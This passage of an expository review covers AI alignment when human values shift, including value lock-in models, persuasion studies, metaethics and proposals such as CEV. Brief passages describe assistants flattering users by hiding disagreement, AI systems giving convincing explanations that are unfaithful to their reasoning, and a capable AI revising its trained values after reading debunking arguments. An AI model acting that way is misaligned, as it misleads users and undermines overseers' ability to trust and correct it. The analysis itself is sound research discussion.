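Suppose the environment moves in one direction at a constant speed v. Eventually the person and the assistant also move at speed v, each at a fixed distance behind. For M to move at speed v, λ(V − M) must equal v, so the assistant trails the person by v/λ. The person must move at speed v too, although the assistant pulls them back by α × v/λ at every step. Their pull towards the environment therefore has to equal v + αv/λ, and dividing by w gives their distance from it:

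- The user trails the environment by (α + λ)/(λw) × v.
- The assistant trails the environment by (α + λ + w)/(λw) × v.
- The gap between them is 1/λ × v.

Dividing these distances by v gives the lag in steps. In the paper's default settings, α and λ are 0.1 and w is 0.05. The user's lag is then 0.2/0.005 = 40 steps, so they hold the values that suited the environment 40 steps ago. The assistant's lag is 50 steps. Without AI influence (α = 0), the user's lag would be only 20 steps. The table shows the effect of changing one setting.

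| Situation | α | λ | User's lag | Assistant's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI influence | 0 | – | 20 | – |
| Default settings | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 50 |
| Assistant updates faster | 0.1 | 0.5 | 24 | 26 |
| Assistant updates more slowly | 0.1 | 0.02 | 120 | 170 |
| Assistant has more influence | 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 | 130 |

The user's lag also equals (1/w) × (1 + α/λ), so the harm depends on α/λ, the ratio of the assistant's influence to its updating speed. Even a very influential assistant causes little delay if it updates its record quickly enough.

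The lag also grows if people learn about the world through the assistant. In an extension of the model, the assistant's record determines a fraction φ of what the user perceives of the environment. With φ at one half and the other settings at their defaults, the lag rises from 40 steps to 90.

The doubling from 20 steps to 40 depends on the environment drifting steadily in one direction. In the default simulations, the environment wanders in random directions instead, so many of its movements cancel out. Under the same two equations, the default assistant then increases the user's typical distance from the environment by about a third.

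### The trust trap

The gap between user and assistant, 1/λ steps, doesn't depend on α. With λ at 0.1, they are 10 steps apart whether the assistant's influence is weak or strong. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people use an assistant less as its record of their values gets worse, according to this formula:

probability of use = e^(−γ × (gap between user and assistant)²)

By default, γ is 5 and the environment drifts by 0.002 per step, so the gap is 0.02 and the probability of use is 99.8%. If α rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the user's lag triples to 120 steps, but the probability of use stays at 99.8%. The researchers call this a trust trap, because users have no reason to complain about an assistant that still seems to understand them, even as it makes them lag further behind the environment.

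Flattery would make the trap harder to escape. If an assistant hides its disagreement with users, they will be slow to notice even a large gap, if they notice it at all. A developer who judged assistants by user satisfaction wouldn't notice the trap either.

### Sudden changes

The researchers also tested sudden changes, such as a crisis that makes familiar norms obsolete. In simulations with 1,000 users, they moved the environment by 0.8 units and counted the steps until average well-being returned to 90% of its earlier level. They measured well-being by how closely users' values fitted the environment. Recovery took longer as α rose, and the delay grew sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

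In another test, they moved the environment by 1.5 units at step 30 and followed two populations until step 150. The population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, but the one with α = 0.5 stayed far from the environment, and its members kept using their assistants heavily.

The researchers' stability proof implies that the second population, which they describe as trapped, is trapped only temporarily. When everyone faces the same environment and it stops moving, people eventually reach it for any positive values of α, λ and w. With λ and w at their defaults, the equations imply that 120 steps after the change, about 37% of the distance remains when α is 0.5 and about 6% when α is 0.1. Lock-in in this model is therefore a long delay, which can still do lasting damage if people make irreversible decisions in the meantime.

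The delay also spreads to institutions if they follow public opinion. Tomašev and colleagues model an environment that moves partly under outside pressure and partly towards the population's average values. If institutions respond at the same rate as people learn, 0.05, society's norms would change at half the speed of the outside pressure without AI influence, and at a third of that speed with the default assistants. The researchers call this double stagnation because people slow institutions down, which then gives people less to adapt to.

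As a remedy, the researchers propose an assistant that reduces its influence and updates its record faster when a user is far from the environment. It has to do both, because if it only reduces its influence, its stale record pulls the user back later. But the assistant would need to know where the environment is, which would mean already knowing which values suit the times. The researchers admit that a real system would have to rely on substitute signals.

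### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that the environment contains a best set of values. Someone ahead of their time scores as badly as someone equally far behind it. If a society drifts towards accepting torture, people who adapt slowly score badly in the model, and an assistant that reminds people of their earlier values looks harmful. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this and say that strong attachment to past preferences might protect people from some harmful shifts. The lag formulas still hold then, but whether a lag is bad depends on whether the old values deserved protection.

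The model also assumes that the assistant pulls users towards a record of the past. The researchers prove that more influence always makes people worse off under steady drift, but this result depends on that assumption. If the assistant pulled equally hard towards the present environment, the user's lag would be 1/(w + α), or about 7 steps with the default settings, compared with 20 without AI. Real assistants do some of both. They may remember what a user said last year, but they also bring up facts and opinions that are new to the user. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI systems moved many people to positions they had opposed.

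Assistants can also pull people towards the developer's values. In another extension, the developer gives every assistant the same fixed principles. In one example, two unconnected communities have best values of +1 and −1, and the principles are at 0. If assistants weigh the principles as heavily as their own users (both rates at 0.1) and the other settings keep their defaults, the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5. The principles halve the difference between the communities, and this effect involves no time lag.

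Finally, the researchers chose all the parameters themselves and estimated none from data, so we don't know how long a step is in calendar time. The default assistant adds 20 steps to the lag, which hardly matters if a step is a day but amounts to two decades if it is a year. The model also leaves out cohort replacement, because its population never changes. Young people who reach adulthood have no long record for an assistant to pull them back to, which should make a whole society's values harder to hold in place than those of a fixed group of users. The model shows what to measure, especially the ratio of α to λ, but not whether lock-in is happening.

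### When everyone consults the same model

Personal assistants could hold each person near their own past. A shared model could instead bring people together around one view and keep them there. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that this happens because a model learns its opinions from users and then repeats them to the same users, who mistake them for independent confirmation. (Qiu also led the ProgressGym study.)

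In their formal model, people estimate an unknown number from noisy measurements. They report their beliefs to an AI, which combines them and broadcasts the result, and everyone treats the broadcast as new evidence. Part of it is their own earlier belief coming back, so they count it twice. The AI then learns from these overconfident beliefs, and the cycle repeats. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone becomes certain of a false answer if:

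(number of people) × (the AI's trust in each person) × (each person's trust in the AI) > 1

Trust here is the fraction of the other side's claimed reliability that each side accepts, so a trust of 1 means accepting the claim in full. With 100 people and trust of 0.2 on both sides, the product of the number of people and the two trust values is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. Each round trip through the AI then multiplies the recycled confidence by about four, while new measurements add only a constant amount. The errors in the earliest measurements soon outweigh everything people learn later. If the product is below 1, the recycled confidence fades and people find the right answer.

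The threshold looks easy to cross with millions of users because it assumes the AI adds up their beliefs as if each were separate evidence. If the AI instead averaged 100 people's beliefs, its trust in each would be 1/100. The product would then equal each person's trust in the AI, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues make the related point in a footnote that people give less weight to each member of a larger group. They also accept that independent fact-checking works against lock-in. The proof concerns beliefs that can be true or false, so it extends to values only if people can be mistaken about those too.

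They next simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, each playing a person with an opinion taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played a trusted authority that read everyone's opinions and announced a summary. On all four topics, opinions ended up near one extreme. In one debate, about whether people will remember the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring, the group started split into two camps and was almost unanimous after 200 rounds.

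This is weak evidence about humans. The simulated people were copies of one model, which the researchers had told to trust the authority. The copies received no new facts and never talked to each other. Copies of a model may agree with a summary because they would have written it themselves.

Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations that Bhatia and colleagues used as training examples. It covers 167,062 users over about a year. Qiu's team extracted the concepts in users' messages, selected the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were. If the feedback loop exists, variety should fall over time, and faster after a new version of the model replaces an old one.

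The results were mixed. Variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version arrived. But when the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences between them, the effect on the main measure narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The effects on the other five measures were also negative, but only two were significant.

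Even a clear fall would be hard to interpret. A user who stops asking about religion and asks more about elections may not have changed any values. A new version may attract different users, or it may be better at particular tasks, which people then bring to it more often. The data also don't show whether the drops occurred because the new versions had learned from users or because of something else new about them. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They also note that reviews of a similar theory, that recommender systems create echo chambers, haven't reached a definite conclusion.

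### The worry that values change too fast

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, has the opposite concern, that AI will change people's values quickly and for the worse. He calls this value corruption, and it could happen even if every AI system is trying to help. In 2018 he guessed that the existential risk from well-meaning AI corrupting human values was comparable to the risk from AI with bad motives, and that each was above 20% if people build superhuman AI. His reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figures.

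People's values may be stable only under the kinds of change they have already lived through. Engineers don't assume that a machine will work in untested conditions, and Dai thinks we shouldn't assume that the values of the people who instruct AI systems will hold up in them either. If AI compresses generations of social and technological change into a few years, people's values may change just as quickly, before anyone understands how to tell good changes from bad ones. Dai also suspects that people hold many of their values because doing so is the easiest way to look virtuous to others. What looks virtuous can change fast once people start copying each other, and young people, whose values are less settled, may grow up with the new standard.

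A few careful people might protect themselves, for instance by reflecting on their values away from competition and persuasion while AI systems handle their affairs. But most people give little thought to how their values change and probably wouldn't bother.

The persuasion experiments give Dai's worry some support, since AI systems changed people's minds quickly, and about as well with false claims as with true ones. The follow-up counts against the worry, because most of the change disappeared within months. The panel surveys also suggest that most adults' views are hard to change permanently, although those surveys ended before people had AI assistants.

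The two worries are compatible. A shared model could move a population quickly to a new consensus and then hold it there, which is roughly what happened in Qiu and colleagues' simulations. Personal assistants could also slow change on topics where they remember a user's views, while AI-run campaigns speed it up on other topics.

### What data would decide

The theories make different predictions about people who use AI heavily, compared with similar people who don't.

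| Theory | How fast users' values change | Differences between users | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal lock-in | More slowly | Persist | Users respond late to major events |
| Shared lock-in | Fast at first, then hardly at all | Shrink | Drops follow versions trained on users' own data |
| Corruption | Faster | Could grow or shrink | Users reject the changes once they learn what caused them |
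| No effect | At the same speed | Unchanged | None |

Comparing heavy users with everyone else wouldn't be enough, because heavy users may be younger or follow the news more closely. Qiu and colleagues call for randomised trials. They suggest that AI companies run them on their own chatbots, or that outside researchers use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. A company could give a random half of its users an assistant that remembers their opinions and the other half one that forgets them. If the first group's values changed more slowly, that would support Tomašev and colleagues' model. Varying how quickly the assistant updates its memory would then help estimate α and λ.

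To test for shared lock-in, the company would need two versions of a model that differ only in whether they learned from recent users. To test for corruption, researchers could correct any false claims an assistant had made and see whether the user kept the changed views. A quick change in views wouldn't be enough to show corruption, since people can change their minds quickly for good reasons.

The number of people such trials need depends on the topic. In the longest panel studies, people's answers shifted by about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. Suppose everyone was moving in the same direction and assistants halved that movement. A trial comparing final answers would then need about 13,000 people in each group for a decade, by the usual rule for an 80% chance of detecting a difference. On a contested issue where assistants made a difference of five percentage points, about 1,600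 per group would be enough. Researchers should therefore start with topics on which opinion is already moving. They should also repeat some questions within each session to measure noise.

Randomly assigning individuals to use an AI assistant would still miss part of its effect on values. People without an assistant live among people who have one, read what they write and obey laws they voted for. If AI slows or speeds up changes in values through friends and institutions, it will affect both groups, and the difference between them will understate its effect. To measure this indirect effect, researchers would have to randomise whole schools or towns.

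## Whether right and wrong move when preferences do

Between 2010 and 2011, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 44% to 53% in Gallup's polls. If the right target for an American assistant were whatever most Americans prefer, an assistant that treated same-sex marriages as invalid would have been aligned in 2010 and misaligned a year later. In 2012, support was exactly 50%, so this standard could not have determined whether the assistant was aligned.

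Hardly anyone thinks right and wrong change whenever people's preferences do. Slavery was immoral even when many people thought it permissible, as *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation* (2020) points out, and it would still be immoral if everyone came to accept it. Yet the moving-target argument rests on the premise that the right target is an aggregate of people's subjective preferences. Whether that premise is defensible depends on metaethics, the study of what, if anything, makes moral claims true.

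### Subjectivists, realists and constructivists

Klenk and van de Poel (2023) distinguish a change in people's convictions about value from a change in the values those convictions are supposed to capture. Opinion surveys can only record convictions, and philosophers disagree about whether anything besides convictions can change.

A simple subjectivist thinks right and wrong change when people's preferences do. On this view, an act is right if people approve of it, so the target for alignment is G(t), the aggregate of everyone's preferences at time t. A simple subjectivist can dismiss the effect of a poll's question order as bad measurement, but has no grounds for calling a real change of opinion a mistake.

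A moral realist thinks that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone's attitude to them. On this view, people's opinions are only evidence about what is right, and when opinion changes, only our estimate changes. In the same way, the Earth was already going round the Sun before astronomers came to believe it. A developer who is a realist has to ask why opinion changed, because the estimate should change if people heard a better argument but not if they copied a celebrity.

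For a constructivist, the right answer is whatever a certain procedure of reasoning would produce. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, thinks sound reasoning commits every rational agent to the same basic morality, whatever they wanted at the start. Sharon Street thinks the reasoning starts from the attitudes a person happens to have, so people with very different attitudes could reason perfectly and reach different truths. We can write the constructivist's target as C(u1(t), …, un(t)), where C is the fixed procedure and each u is one person's preferences at time t. On Korsgaard's view, C gives the same result whatever those preferences are, so the target stays the same when they change, but on Street's view the target could change with them.

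### Lewis's dispositional theory

The philosopher David Lewis offered a more careful kind of subjectivism in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), a set of three symposium papers. On his definition, a thing counts as a value exactly when we have a disposition to value it in ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains what the terms mean:

- To value something is to desire to desire it. Alice, who craved fast food but had asked her assistant to refuse it, desires it without valuing it.
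- The ideal conditions are ones of imaginative acquaintance, in which a person has vividly imagined what the thing would be like.
- Who "we" are depends on how widely people share these dispositions. In the extreme case, a speaker who calls something a value speaks only for themselves.

Such theories are appealing partly because they make sense of moral motivation. In his contribution to the symposium, Michael Smith starts from a puzzle. Moral judgments seem to be beliefs, and someone who judges an act right normally has some motive to do it, yet a belief alone doesn't seem to motivate anyone. The link to motivation is easier to understand if a belief about value is a belief about what we would want under suitable conditions.

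Under Lewis's theory, people can also be wrong about values. A slaveholder may approve of slavery only because he has never seriously imagined his own children being sold. If imagining this would make him stop valuing slavery, then it was never a value for him, even if he said it was. People's opinions can therefore change a lot while the values an AI is meant to align with stay the same.

But the dispositions might change. People with a different upbringing, or different brains, might imagine cruelty vividly and still want to want it. *Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False* argues that theories of this type would probably have to allow that kicking dogs would be morally required if humans had different emotional reactions. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* raises the same problem, noting that we insist morality would be the same even if our moral feelings were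 different.

### Tying "good" to what we are like now

A common reply is to tie the word "good" to the dispositions we actually have at present. Suppose a clothes shop defines "tall" as taller than the average adult of 2026. If people grow over the next century, more of them will be tall, but the standard won't have moved. Applied to value, the two definitions are:

- Floating: x is good at time t if people at time t would value it under ideal conditions.
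- Fixed: x is good at any time if we, as we are in 2026, would value it under ideal conditions.

If a chemical in the water made everyone born after 2040 enjoy cruelty, even on full reflection, cruelty would become good under the floating definition. It would still be bad under the fixed definition, because our current reactions set the standard and we would be horrified.

The trouble is that people in 2050 can tie the word to themselves in the same way.

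| Who is speaking | Cruelty in 2026 | Cruelty in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| People in 2026 | Bad | Bad |
| People in 2050, after the chemical | Good | Good |

Each generation now has a fixed standard, but the standards differ, and the definition gives no reason to prefer ours. This is a form of what Stojanovic, in *(Metaethical) Relativism*, calls semantic relativism, in which the truth of a moral claim depends on a further parameter, in this case when the speaker lives.

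Lewis thought that the device made the worry harder to express but did not remove it. He wrote that we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze, and that we would then have spoken truly in calling them values. Ordinary usage also does not clearly settle which definition is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism*, Lewis held that his equation was true by meaning only on some ways of making our everyday concepts precise.

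A developer who adopted the fixed definition would have a stable target, but would still have to work out what people would value under ideal conditions and how to weigh those values. Nolan notes that Lewis declined to explain how to balance values and believed that they conflict in ways that even God could not fully resolve. Lewis also denied that the right act is always the one that produces the most value. He seems to have thought it wrong to steal in order to give more to people in distant poverty, even if the theft did more good than harm. An AI system that maximised everything Lewis counted as a value might therefore do things he thought wrong.

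### The argument from the past

People who warn against locking in present values often appeal to history. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If someone had aligned a powerful AI system to the dominant values of 1800, it would have entrenched slavery.
2. That would have been a terrible mistake.
3. People in 1800 were as confident in their values as we are in ours.
4. So our values probably contain serious mistakes too, and we shouldn't entrench them.

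ProgressGym uses a similar idea to try to make AI systems anticipate moral progress. But different metaethical views support different steps of the argument.

| View | Was slavery wrong in 1800, where opinion favoured it? | Is it a mistake to entrench our present opinions? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple subjectivism | No | No, because they stay right as long as people hold them |
| "Good" tied to our present opinions | Yes | No, because they are right by definition |
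| Lewis's theory, tied to our present dispositions | Yes, if we would reject it under ideal conditions | Yes, wherever ideal conditions would change our minds |
| Street's constructivism | Yes, if sound reasoning from the attitudes of 1800 would have condemned it | Yes, wherever such reasoning would change our minds |
| Realism | Yes, if it is wrong whatever anyone thinks | Yes, wherever we are mistaken |

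A simple subjectivist can't use the argument. If whatever people approve of is right, an AI system that kept everyone approving of slavery would have kept slavery right. If "good" is instead tied to our present opinions, a subjectivist can condemn the system of 1800 but has no reason to doubt those opinions. The argument works only if what people approve of can differ from what is right. It can differ under realism, and also under a subjectivism that appeals to what people would value under better conditions. A subjectivist can therefore use the argument only by giving up the claim that the alignment target is an aggregate of people's current preferences.

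The argument also assumes that the change since 1800 was progress. It seems like progress to us, but that is weak evidence, because it would seem so whatever values we had ended up with. Suppose that values move at random, one unit up or down each decade. The typical distance between values n decades apart is then √n, so values were about 5 units from ours 25 decades ago, about 3 units away 9 decades ago, and 1 unit away last decade. Looking back, we would see people gradually approaching our views, although nothing was guiding them.

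How a change happened is better evidence of progress. Defenders of slavery relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved and ignored what those people wanted. In Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti, enslaved people made up nearly nine tenths of the population in 1789. A system that gave equal weight to the preferences everyone there held at the time would be unlikely to have entrenched slavery. To that extent, the mistake was in the weights. It supports the lesson that a developer should check whose preferences the target leaves out, which is narrower than the lesson that "our values are probably wrong".

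### Hanson's case that change can be harmful

The economist Robin Hanson draws nearly the opposite lesson from history. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares a culture to a car that stays on the road only if its driver can see and steer well enough for its speed. He thinks natural selection keeps cultures well adapted, but only if there are enough different cultures, and enough pressure against the ones that work badly, to keep up with how fast conditions and the cultures themselves change.

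Hanson argues that the world met these requirements three hundred years ago. It had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, population doubled only about once every thousand years, and war, famine and disease destroyed cultures that went wrong. Now the world economy doubles in less than 20 years, a single elite culture dominates, and cultures rarely die. Activists, whom we treat as heroes, push for changes that have little to do with adaptation. Businesses still improve because firms can vary their methods and fail one at a time, but it is hard for anyone to vary shared norms alone. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024, traces his argument to the biological claim that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them.

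His main example of harmful drift is low fertility. He expects the world's population to peak and decline until insular religious groups that double every 20 years, such as the Amish, replace everyone else. This is arithmetically possible, since a group of one million doubling at that rate would reach 8 billion in 260 years, but their descendants would have to keep both the faith and the large families for all 13 doublings.

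Countries have moved apart on most of the values the World Values Survey tracks, which is some evidence against Hanson's picture of a single world culture. But his claim is mainly about elites, and national averages could hide growing agreement among them. If he is right, AI could make the problem worse. The models Zhang and colleagues tested vary much less than people do, so widespread reliance on them might reduce the variety that selection depends on.

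Even if Hanson is right about the mechanism, a maladaptive value isn't necessarily wrong. Slave-owning societies survived for thousands of years. Hanson replies that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants their descendants to achieve something should want them to be well adapted. That gives people a reason to care about survival, but not a reason to judge everything else by it. A commenter on *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, another of Hanson's posts, asks whether we would be better off if someone had frozen our culture in 1500, when most people would have been horrified by women voting and owning land.

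Hanson's argument is mainly a reason to doubt the assumption, built into ProgressGym's scoring, that later values are better. A developer who automatically follows changes in opinion would follow harmful changes as readily as improvements. Still, Hanson doesn't recommend freezing culture, which would stop it from adapting to new conditions.

### Advice from a better-informed self

If neither past nor present opinion is reliable, a developer could aim at idealised preferences, meaning what people would want under better conditions. Peter Railton developed one influential version in the 1980s. He imagines a traveller called Lonnie, who feels miserable in a foreign country and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated, and milk is hard to digest. Railton says that what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind and situation,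 would want Lonnie to want, which in this case is clear fluids.

The adviser says what he would want for himself if he were about to be in Lonnie's position, which may differ from what he wants as he is. Smith later gave the example of a squash player who is furious after losing badly. If the player were calm and fully rational, he would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But while furious, he might hit his opponent if he got that close, so his ideal self would advise him to leave the court.

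In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith applied this idea to morality. On his account, a fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has reasoned until their desires fit together as well as possible. We have reason to do what such a version of ourselves would want us to do in our actual circumstances. Smith adds that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. If that is true, the target for alignment no longer depends on who is asked or when.

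David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could have all the information the adviser needs. To compare two lives fairly, the adviser would have to know what living each one is like, and what some lives are like depends on the person not knowing certain things. An Amish woman who doesn't know what other lives she could lead experiences her own differently from someone who has tried the alternatives. One reply is that the adviser could live each life in turn, forget it before the next, and remember them all at the end. But we don't know whether a mind could hold all those memories at once, or what it would want if it did.

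Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that anyone who had absorbed so much information would be a very different person, and that it is unclear why you should accept that person's wishes as an account of your own good. Sobel suggested that the adviser might see your life as we see a life with severe brain damage, and conclude that you would be better off dead. The question Parfit and Pettigrew raised about earlier and later selves therefore applies to the ideal self too.

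A defender can adopt a more modest idealisation, in which the adviser knows only the facts that matter for the decision. Lonnie's adviser can tell him about dehydration without having lived a thousand lives. This works well when a choice rests on a plain mistake, but less well for choices such as L. A. Paul's example of having a child, where the relevant information includes what the new life would be like.

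### Why the order of reflection matters

Two people who start with the same views could end up disagreeing if they hear the same arguments in different orders. In a toy example, a person's view of a practice is a number from −1 (opposed) to +1 (in favour) and starts at 0. Each argument in favour moves the view half the remaining distance towards +1, and each argument against moves it half the remaining distance towards −1.

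| Order | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|
| In favour, then against | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Against, then in favour | −0.5 | +0.25 |

If this person keeps hearing the two arguments in turn, their view ends up swinging between about +0.33 and −0.33, depending on which they heard last, so longer reflection doesn't settle it. Someone who gave each argument equal weight would end at 0 in either order. Real people are probably somewhere between these two cases, since the order of Gallup's questions apparently changed people's answers by nearly ten points.

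A developer could respond by simulating reflection in many orders and counting only the conclusions that nearly all the simulations reach. That removes the arbitrariness, but it may leave very few conclusions on the questions people disagree about.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which extends idealisation to the whole of humanity. He intended it for an AI system far more intelligent than people. He uses "volition" to mean what someone wants, which may differ from what they presently decide. If you want a diamond that is in box B, but choose box A because you think the diamond is there, your volition is still for box B.

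CEV has roughly these steps:

1. Start from the people who exist now, with their actual minds.
2. Predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together".
3. Estimate how uncertain each prediction is and how far a person's extrapolated wishes contradict each other.
4. Act where the extrapolated wishes of different people agree. Require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and more agreement for a narrowly specified future than for one that leaves people many options.
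5. If people's extrapolated wishes include a different procedure, replace CEV with that one.

Step 4 partly answers the objections about order and disagreement, because the system acts only where the extrapolations converge. Step 5 means that today's programmers don't make the final decision. Yudkowsky wanted the procedure to allow for moral growth, so that an AI system would not preserve its builders' moral errors.

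Whether CEV would have avoided the errors of 1800 depends on how much the extrapolated result still reflects the views people started with. Suppose that reflection closes 90% of the distance between each person's present view and one fixed common view. If the average present view shifts by 20 points, the idealised target shifts by 2. If reflection closes only 30% of the distance, the target shifts by 14. The target would be the same whatever the starting date only if reflection closed the whole distance.

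Smith and Yudkowsky both hope for a great deal of convergence, but neither can guarantee it. Smith points out that moral argument sometimes brings people to agree, and accepts that if fully rational people would not converge, there are no moral facts of the sort he describes. The survey evidence gives some reason for both hope and doubt, because people seem to agree widely about what is good but disagree more about how much each good thing matters. Better information could settle disputes that rest on factual errors, but no fact obviously settles how much loyalty to one's family should count against fairness to strangers.

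The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that CEV leaves several choices open, including whose volition to extrapolate. The starting group might include or exclude people with severe dementia, and if it contains only humans, the result could be ungenerous to animals and digital minds. One could let the extrapolated humans widen the group, but they might choose not to.

The practical obstacle is the prediction in step 2. The language models that Saha and colleagues tested often got the direction of past shifts in opinion on democracy and inequality wrong. Researchers could check those predictions against surveys, but no survey can show what we would prefer after centuries of careful thought. It would be hard to contradict a developer who claimed that their system served humanity's idealised preferences, so there is reason to be cautious about giving such a system much power.

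### If evolution produced our values

Idealisation might also remove far more of our values than we expect. Suppose you believe that baobab trees grow naturally in Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, use this example to introduce arguments that our values lack justification for a similar reason. According to these arguments, natural selection shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was morally true.

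Some debunking arguments target only particular moral attitudes, such as our taste for retribution or our tendency to put our own species first. Others target the whole of morality. Dale and Saad think these global arguments are the most threatening but arguably the least plausible, since it can be reasonable to reject an argument that would overturn a huge part of what we believe. They don't claim that any particular debunking argument succeeds, but they think even an inconclusive one should affect how confident we are in different moral views, and so what we should align AI systems with.

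Street concluded from such an argument that moral truth must depend on our attitudes, because it would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to it. Dale and Saad argue that evolutionary arguments can undermine moral beliefs even if subjectivists or constructivists are right that moral truth depends on our attitudes. They imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, in a world where the moral truth is whatever people would accept after fully informed reflection. If people would give up that belief after learning where it came from, then evidence about its evolutionary origin is evidence that it is false. These arguments can also affect an aggregate of preferences, because people may change their preferences when they hear them, or may want an AI system to take into account the best evidence about the origins of their values.

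A capable AI system could also encounter such an argument after release and revise its values. It might notice that its developers shaped those values by methods that don't reliably track moral truth, and treat its training as we would treat the pill. Dale and Saad think it would be hopeless to hide the arguments from a capable system and risky to train it to accept them all. They would rather it changed its values too little than too much. Responding badly to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, while responding well won't make a dangerous one safe. People can also correct excessive caution later.

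To achieve this, they propose a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which can act only if most or all of the members agree. In a test they suggest but did not run, developers would set up three copies of GPT-4 as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who believes in duties that hold whatever the consequences) and a defender of common-sense morality. They would give the copies invented evidence that evolution explains away our belief that early death is bad, then ask them to vote on killing a hypothetical person in return for a slightly larger budget. The parliament would pass the test if at least one member voted against the killing.

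The protection depends on the members making different mistakes. If a bad argument persuades each of three members 10% of the time, independently, it persuades all three only 0.1% of the time. If the members are copies that tend to fail together, the figure could be close to 10%. Giving copies of one model different instructions may not change their reasoning much. Dale and Saad also mention varying the training data and architectures. They concede that the approach is much less appealing where delay is dangerous, as in motorway driving. Inaction can be wrong over longer periods too. A parliament that needed unanimity to change anything in 1800 might have left slavery in place.

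### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that representing human values as a formal object, such as a reward model or a written constitution, and then optimising towards it will not produce robust alignment by itself. The argument combines three philosophical problems.

David Hume described the gap between "is" and "ought" in the 18th century. No set of purely factual statements entails a statement about what ought to happen. A record that someone chose answer A over answer B is the same whether they acted on a deep conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding, and we can't learn which choice they ought to have made by collecting more records of the same type.

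Another is value pluralism, which Spizzirri takes from Isaiah Berlin. If liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, no single scale can represent them all. A developer could keep several scores and discard only the options that are worse on every one, but the system must still choose among the remaining options, which requires a weighting that nobody has justified.

Finally, AI systems change the world in ways that make old concepts ambiguous. Suppose a developer trains a system to be transparent, meaning it explains its reasoning clearly. The system later becomes able to write clear, convincing explanations that don't match how it reached its answer. "Transparent" could now mean clear or faithful, and the developer can't tell from the old training data which one people cared about. Spizzirri thinks new data wouldn't help, because raters can't reliably tell the two apart.

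According to Spizzirri, each solution requires the others. Learning values from data requires the data to converge, but pluralism prevents that. Weighting conflicting values requires moral grounds, which data can't supply, and preferences about how to resolve conflicts are themselves values that can conflict. Either solution would go out of date as concepts changed, and constant updating only produces "a moving trap".

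The argument from Hume proves less than Spizzirri needs. It shows that a developer must add a moral premise to the data, but so must everyone who draws a moral conclusion from facts. Lewis's definition is such a premise. If he is right, facts about what people would value under ideal conditions are facts about value, and choices are imperfect evidence of them. Spizzirri would rightly reply that this premise is disputed, but it could still be true. Spizzirri concedes that if realists are right, the gap between facts and values becomes a problem of knowledge, since we couldn't tell when we had found the right values. That is a serious difficulty, but people who try to live well face it too.

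Pluralism is a stronger objection to scoring values on a single scale than to basing a target on people's attitudes. Lewis accepted that values are incommensurable and still thought our dispositions determine what they are. People constantly choose between such values, for instance when they leave a good job to look after a parent, and we don't usually conclude that they have no values or have betrayed them. A system could choose in a similar way and report that the losing side had a real claim, but it couldn't honestly present the result as the one correct answer.

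The point about changing concepts is the most relevant to a moving target, because it shows how a target can go out of date without anyone's preferences changing. But the example doesn't show that new data are useless. Once people have noticed the difference between a clear explanation and a faithful one, a developer can ask which they want, and most would probably want both. Developers would still need better tests of AI systems to detect unfaithful explanations.

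Spizzirri defines robust alignment as keeping the same underlying normative commitments when a system gains new abilities or meets new situations, but later argues that a system whose values change with circumstances may be working correctly. These claims are compatible only if we can distinguish underlying commitments, which must stay the same, from other values, which may change. Spizzirri gives no test for distinguishing them, and without one we couldn't tell whether a system whose values had changed had become wiser or misaligned.

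Spizzirri proposes an alternative in which developers create conditions for an AI system to develop values through interaction, much as children do. Spizzirri doesn't want developers to abandon current methods, which make systems more helpful and less harmful. The paper leaves the details to later work and admits that such values might diverge from human ones in ways that are hard to predict. Developers would still have to choose the training environment and decide what counts as success, and people who disagree about values would have reason to disagree about both.

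## Setting a target that allows for disagreement and can be revised

People may still disagree after a developer has collected their preferences, allowed for noise and tried to work out what they would want on reflection. The developer can then build a system that accommodates the disagreement, an approach researchers call pluralistic alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms. The table applies them to the question of whether schools should ban phones, assuming that 60% of people say yes.

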